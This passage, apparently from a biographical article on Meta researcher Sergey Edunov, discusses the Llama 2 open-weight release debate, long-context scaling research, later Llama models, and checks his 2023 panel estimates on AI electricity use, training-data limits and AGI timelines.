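Llama 2 was an open-weight release, so Meta published the trained models' parameters for others to run and modify. It released the base and chat models in three sizes but held back the 34-billion-parameter version because the team lacked time to test it sufficiently for unsafe behaviour. According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), the original LLaMA's licence had not allowed commercial use. Llama 2's custom licence did, but users had to follow an acceptable use policy. Meta also listed illegal uses and uses in languages other than English as outside the model's intended scope.

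Touvron and colleagues wrote that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". They argued that it would make the models safer because outside researchers, companies and civil society would help find and fix risks. They also argued that it would spread expertise beyond a few large companies, let small businesses build products on models they could not afford to train, and spare other developers the cost of repeating the pretraining.

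The objection is that a company can't take back such a release. It can correct or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone with the parameters can also train the model further and remove its safeguards. The base Llama 2 models had no safety fine-tuning to remove. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that some of Meta's executives were also concerned about misuse.

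Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that people might use chatbots to produce misinformation or to learn about bioterrorism and cybercrime. They said they had trained the models to avoid such topics, and that tests for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons had found only "marginal" problems, which they had dealt with. They saw the remaining risks as a reason for more open science. Their case for release did not discuss whether the parameters could be recalled or the safeguards removed.

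Their reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Training a model to refuse offers little protection if users can undo that training. The weapons tests are a better answer, because a model that can provide little useful information to an attacker is fairly safe with or without safeguards. But that argument applies only to models as weak as Llama 2, and developers would have to make it again for every stronger model.

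### Extending Llama 2 to longer texts

Llama 2 could take in 4,096 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words, which is shorter than many reports. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a way to extend this limit without retraining the model from scratch. Edunov is listed 18th of 21 authors, so his part was probably small or supervisory.

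The researchers first asked a model to repeat the opening sentence of a long text. It failed beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after a lot of extra training on long texts. They traced the problem to the way Llama 2 encodes word order. The model groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The difference between two tokens' angles reflects the distance between them, but the rotation also weakens the influence of distant tokens.

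A setting called the base, *b*, controls how fast the pairs turn. The middle pair, for instance, turns by 1/√*b* radians per token. Raising *b* from 10,000 to 500,000 cuts this from 0.01 to about 0.0014 radians, so a token's influence fades more slowly with distance.

After this change, the team continued pretraining on another 400 billion tokens, a fifth of the original amount. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models trained on passages of 32,768 tokens, and the two larger models on passages of 16,384. Longer passages slow training, by about 17% for the largest model, so introducing them late saves computation. Models that trained on long passages from the start were not clearly better. The quality of the added text often mattered more than its length.

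The largest model's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, rose from 53.0 to 79.7. Its predictions also kept improving with more context, and each doubling of the context cut the avoidable part of its prediction error by about 30%. Scores on tests with short texts rose too, including from 35.2 to 41.3 in mathematics. Xiong and colleagues attributed these gains to the additional computation and the new texts. Some of the improvement on long texts may have the same cause, since the original Llama 2 had no such extra training.

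The team also made a chatbot from the largest model. They used Llama 2-Chat to generate questions and answers about long documents and to check its own answers, so they didn't pay people to write these examples. The new chatbot beat a long-context version of GPT-3.5 on seven of ten tasks, though GPT-4 had a higher average score.

### Llama 3 and later models

Llama 3 used the same value of *b*, and its developers cited the long-context paper as evidence for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, reports that training the largest model took almost 50 times as much computation as training the largest Llama 2 model, and used up to about 16,000 GPUs of a newer type. To choose the model's size, the team trained many small models and extrapolated from the results. These pointed to 402 billion parameters, and the team settled on 405 billion.

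To prepare Llama 3's training data, the team used Llama 2 to label sample web pages by whether they met a description of good quality, then trained smaller, faster models on those labels to sort the rest. For fine-tuning, the team replaced PPO with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains the chatbot directly on human comparisons of responses.

| | LLaMA | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
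| Release of largest model | February 2023 | July 2023 | July 2024 |
| Parameters in largest model | 65 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Context length in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | about 128,000 |
| MMLU score | 63.4% | 68.9% | 87.3% |
| Edunov's place in the credits | Not listed | Technical and management leadership | Core contributor |

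The first two MMLU scores are for base models and the third is for a fine-tuned one, so the last increase can't be attributed to better pretraining alone. GPT-4 scored 85.1% in the Llama 3 team's comparison.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" lists Edunov among more than 200 core contributors, defined as people who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. The list is in alphabetical order of first name and includes Al-Dahle, who headed the GenAI organization, so it is evidence of Edunov's long commitment but not of his rank. The case that he helped to lead Llama 3 therefore rests mainly on his senior post in the organization.

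In 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one called Behemoth, which *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes as a teacher for the others. Edunov was probably still at Meta then, but it is unclear what part, if any, he had in the models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta split its AI staff in May 2025 into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which included Llama. A month later, Crouse's *Meta's Tumultuous AI Era May Leave Llama Behind* (2025) relayed a New York Times report that executives had considered "de-investing" in Llama.

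Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, a start-up founder, to revive Meta's AI work. A year after Wang arrived, Meta had a new model, Muse Spark, which *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* called its "most credible" yet. In July 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, discussed what had gone wrong with Llama 4 in an interview with Kantrowitz, *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. Meta also seems to have become less committed to releasing its models openly. In December 2025, Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* said open models had set the company apart "until recently".

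## Public remarks on electricity, training data and artificial general intelligence

In late 2023, a few months after the release of Llama 2, Edunov spoke on a panel titled "Generating Tokens: The Electricity of the GenAI Era". The moderator's account of it in VentureBeat is the best public source for Edunov's opinions about AI in general, since his 2026 podcast appearance was mostly about drug design. However, the account quotes only a few of his sentences and paraphrases the rest.

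The article says the panel took place "last week" at the "Digital Workers Forum" in Silicon Valley. This was almost certainly the Digital Worker Forum in Sunnyvale that the International Digital Worker Association's *Ethics and Practical Applications of AI Agents in US Business Today* (2023) announced for 8 November 2023. The announcement mentions experts from Meta, Nvidia and Google but names no speakers. According to VentureBeat, the other panellists were Nik Spirin of Nvidia and Kevin Tsai of Google.

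### The electricity estimate

Asked whether the world could supply enough electricity for AI, Edunov said, "We can definitely solve this problem." He gave a rough calculation for inference. Nvidia seemed ready to release between one and two million H100s, its leading AI GPU, in 2024. Each draws about 700 watts, which he rounded up to 1 kilowatt to cover cooling and the rest of the data centre. The total is 1 to 2 gigawatts, or the output of about two nuclear reactors, which he said was "not that much" at "the scale of humanity".

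Both conversions are reasonable. The reactor whose output Meta agreed to buy in 2025 produces 1,121 megawatts, according to Fortune's *Meta goes nuclear* (2025). UN News (2026) counted 441 reactors operating worldwide and 71 under construction, so two more would be a small addition. As for the kilowatt per GPU, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) puts the maximum for a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts and average use on busy servers at about 70% of that, or 0.9 kilowatts per GPU. Adding a fifth for cooling and other overheads, the default in *Token Arena* (2026), brings it to 1.07 kilowatts.

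VentureBeat's opening paragraphs present two power plants as enough for all of humanity's AI needs for a year. Edunov told the journalist after the session that he meant only the additional power for the new H100s. His figure excluded the older Nvidia GPUs and other companies' chips that were also running AI.

### 100,000 tokens per person

Edunov also estimated that if all the new GPUs ran "reasonably sized" language models, they would generate about 100,000 tokens per person per day. For 8 billion people, that is 800 trillion tokens a day, or 9.3 billion a second. Each GPU would have to generate about 4,600 tokens a second if there were two million of them, or 9,300 if there were one million.

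Whether an H100 can do this depends on the size of the model, which the article doesn't give. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of inference, puts the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers at nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second. But that is Nvidia's figure for specially prepared models that let the GPU skip half of the multiplications. For ordinary models the peak is about 1,000 trillion, which gives these limits for the three sizes of Llama 2 that Meta released:

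| Parameters | Operations per token | Most tokens per second on one H100 | Share of that limit needed for Edunov's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 71,000 | 6–13% |
| 13 billion | 26 billion | 38,000 | 12–24% |
| 70 billion | 140 billion | 7,100 | 65–130% |

Real systems run well below these limits when they generate text, because the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token. A GPU serving one person at a time mostly waits for memory. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a paper on an Arabic language model, estimated that an A100, the H100's predecessor, would generate only 20 tokens a second this way. Serving many people at once is far more efficient, because each read of the parameters then produces a token for every person. Each GPU would have to serve roughly 230 to 460 people at once, at 20 tokens a second each,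 to reach Edunov's rate.

His estimate was therefore plausible for a model of about 7 billion parameters on busy, well-run servers, and perhaps for one of 13 billion, but much too high for the largest Llama 2. The energy figures also suggest that it was too high for large models. At 1 kilowatt per GPU, Edunov's rate implies 0.11 to 0.22 joules per token, while *Position* gives 3.5 joules for models of around 65 billion parameters, or 1.2 joules if the parameters are compressed to 4 bits. Those measurements are for only eight requests at a time, though, and processing more at once would lower the energy per token.

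People were using far fewer tokens than this. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates worldwide use in mid-2024 at about 125 tokens per person per day, roughly a paragraph. A year later, Google's models alone were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month, or some 4,000 per person per day, though that probably includes users' input as well as the models' answers.

Edunov called 100,000 tokens quite a lot, which was true in 2023. That amount now covers fewer answers, because some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Energy Use of AI Inference* takes 300 tokens as typical for an ordinary answer and 5,000 for a long reasoning task, so 100,000 tokens would cover more than 300 ordinary answers but only 20 long reasoning tasks.

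### How much electricity AI came to use

Two gigawatts drawn continuously for a year come to about 17.5 terawatt-hours. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI used three to four times as much in the United States alone in 2024, 53 to 76 terawatt-hours, with projections of 165 to 326 for 2028.

These totals cover different things from Edunov's figure, so they don't show that he was wrong. His figure was for one model of GPU, sold worldwide in a single year. The American totals include every kind of AI chip, both new and already installed, whether used for training or inference. His calculation also treats all the new GPUs as running for the whole year, although Nvidia would have delivered them gradually.

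Yearly additions allow a closer comparison. The newsletter Infonomena's *"A Billion Times" A.I. Inference Increase* cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI data centres in North America would need 17.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 2.5 in 2023. That is an increase of almost 8 gigawatts a year, about four times Edunov's upper figure. This projection, too, covers all chips.

The arithmetic was sound for one year's H100s, but it was a poor guide to how much electricity AI would soon need, and Meta's own plans exceeded the estimate. Its Prometheus data-centre cluster, which the company expected to open in 2026, needs 1 gigawatt by itself. In January 2026, as CTV News reported in *Meta strikes nuclear power agreements with three companies*, Meta also signed agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035, about the output of six large reactors.

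Reactors also take much longer to obtain than GPUs. Meta (2026) said that the first two new units from one of its suppliers, TerraPower, might deliver power "as early as 2032". Edunov used reactors as a unit of measurement, and his estimate did not cover how long they take to build.

Edunov seems to have been right, in the short run, that electricity was not the main limit. Litowitz and colleagues calculated that the electricity AI used in the United States in 2024 could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world, hundreds of times what people were using, and concluded that the number of installed chips mattered more. They also explain why a calculation like Edunov's goes out of date, which is that people find so many new uses for cheaper tokens that total electricity consumption can rise even as each token takes less.

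### Running out of text

Edunov thought data was a bigger problem than electricity for training new models. He said the whole public internet came to roughly 100 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates and poor material would leave 10 to 20 trillion, and the amount of high-quality text was smaller still. He expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much data as the last. OpenAI had not disclosed how much text it used for GPT-4, but if it was 20 trillion tokens, the next model would need 200 trillion, twice his estimate for the whole public internet.

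He thought researchers could get around this by finding methods that learn more from less data or by turning to other kinds of data, especially video. Spirin added that a lot of text is behind company firewalls and in forums, and that the organizations that own it could use it to adapt existing models. Tsai suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers, so that developers don't have to train it on everything.

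Meta's next models partly fit what Edunov had said. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as Llama 2 and in the middle of his range for the cleaned-up internet. Another tenfold increase would have required 156 trillion, but Llama 4's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens, about twice as much as Llama 3's. That data included images and video, so Meta did turn to the source he had suggested.

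Court records from a copyright case support his point about quality. Thirteen authors sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for downloading their books from "shadow libraries", online collections that offer books without permission, and training Llama on them. The court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) says about two-thirds of the data for the first two Llama generations came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. But Meta especially wanted books, because they are well written and stay coherent over long stretches. One employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP", and the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

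The judge ruled for Meta on the training claim only because these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence that Llama would harm the market for their books. He thought training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Edunov was a witness in the case. According to a joint letter to the court in *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the authors' lawyers questioned him on 6 November 2024 and later asked for more time to question him and several other witnesses, which Meta opposed. The letter does not include his testimony, and being a witness is not evidence that he had any part in obtaining the books.

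The panel article doesn't mention synthetic data (training material generated by models) or reinforcement learning, both of which later became important ways around the shortage of human text. The omission of synthetic data is a little surprising, since Edunov's best-known translation research had shown how well it could work. The Llama 3 team used it heavily in fine-tuning, including about 2.7 million synthetic programming examples. Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to score the answers, so developers can train a model on mathematics or programming without writing out solutions for it to copy. These methods are consistent with Edunov's claim that good human text is limited, but they make his tenfold rule a poor measure of what a better model needs.

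Spirin and Tsai also argued for sharing models. Spirin said society should support the best open foundation models, because developers could then train them once and spend most of their effort on applications. The Llama 2 paper makes a similar argument, but VentureBeat attributes these remarks only to Spirin.

### The prediction about AGI

At the end of the session, the moderator asked how far language models would improve over the next two or three years. Edunov said that progress might continue exponentially or might start to taper off. Either way, he predicted that it would be clear within three to four years whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible with current technology. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but the term has no agreed definition, and the article doesn't give Edunov's.

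Edunov predicted that people would know within three to four years whether AGI was possible, but he did not predict that it would arrive. Counting from November 2023, that period ends between November 2026 and November 2027.

Progress has not tapered off. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had worked on since 1991. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, up from 2.5% for the best system a year earlier. Yet Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that six recent models were given tasks from Epoch's own research work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

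Someone could call the question settled if AGI means solving problems that defeat human experts, but still open if it means replacing an ordinary employee across a whole job. "Current technology" is just as vague, because today's models are still large neural networks that produce one token at a time, but they depend much more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning than the models of 2023 did. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that language models will not lead to AGI, according to dev.ua's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Considers LLM a Dead End Branch*.

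A system that everyone accepted as AGI would prove that AGI was possible, but not having one by the end of 2027 would not prove it impossible, particularly if models were still improving.

### AI risk and regulation

Edunov does not appear to have made any public statement of his own about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, or how governments should regulate it. The organisers of the 2023 forum advertised it as a discussion of the ethics of AI agents, but VentureBeat reports no remarks from him on that subject.

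The Llama 2 paper's case for open release is weak evidence of Edunov's own views because he was one of 68 authors. Meta's positions on safety and regulation are no better evidence of them.
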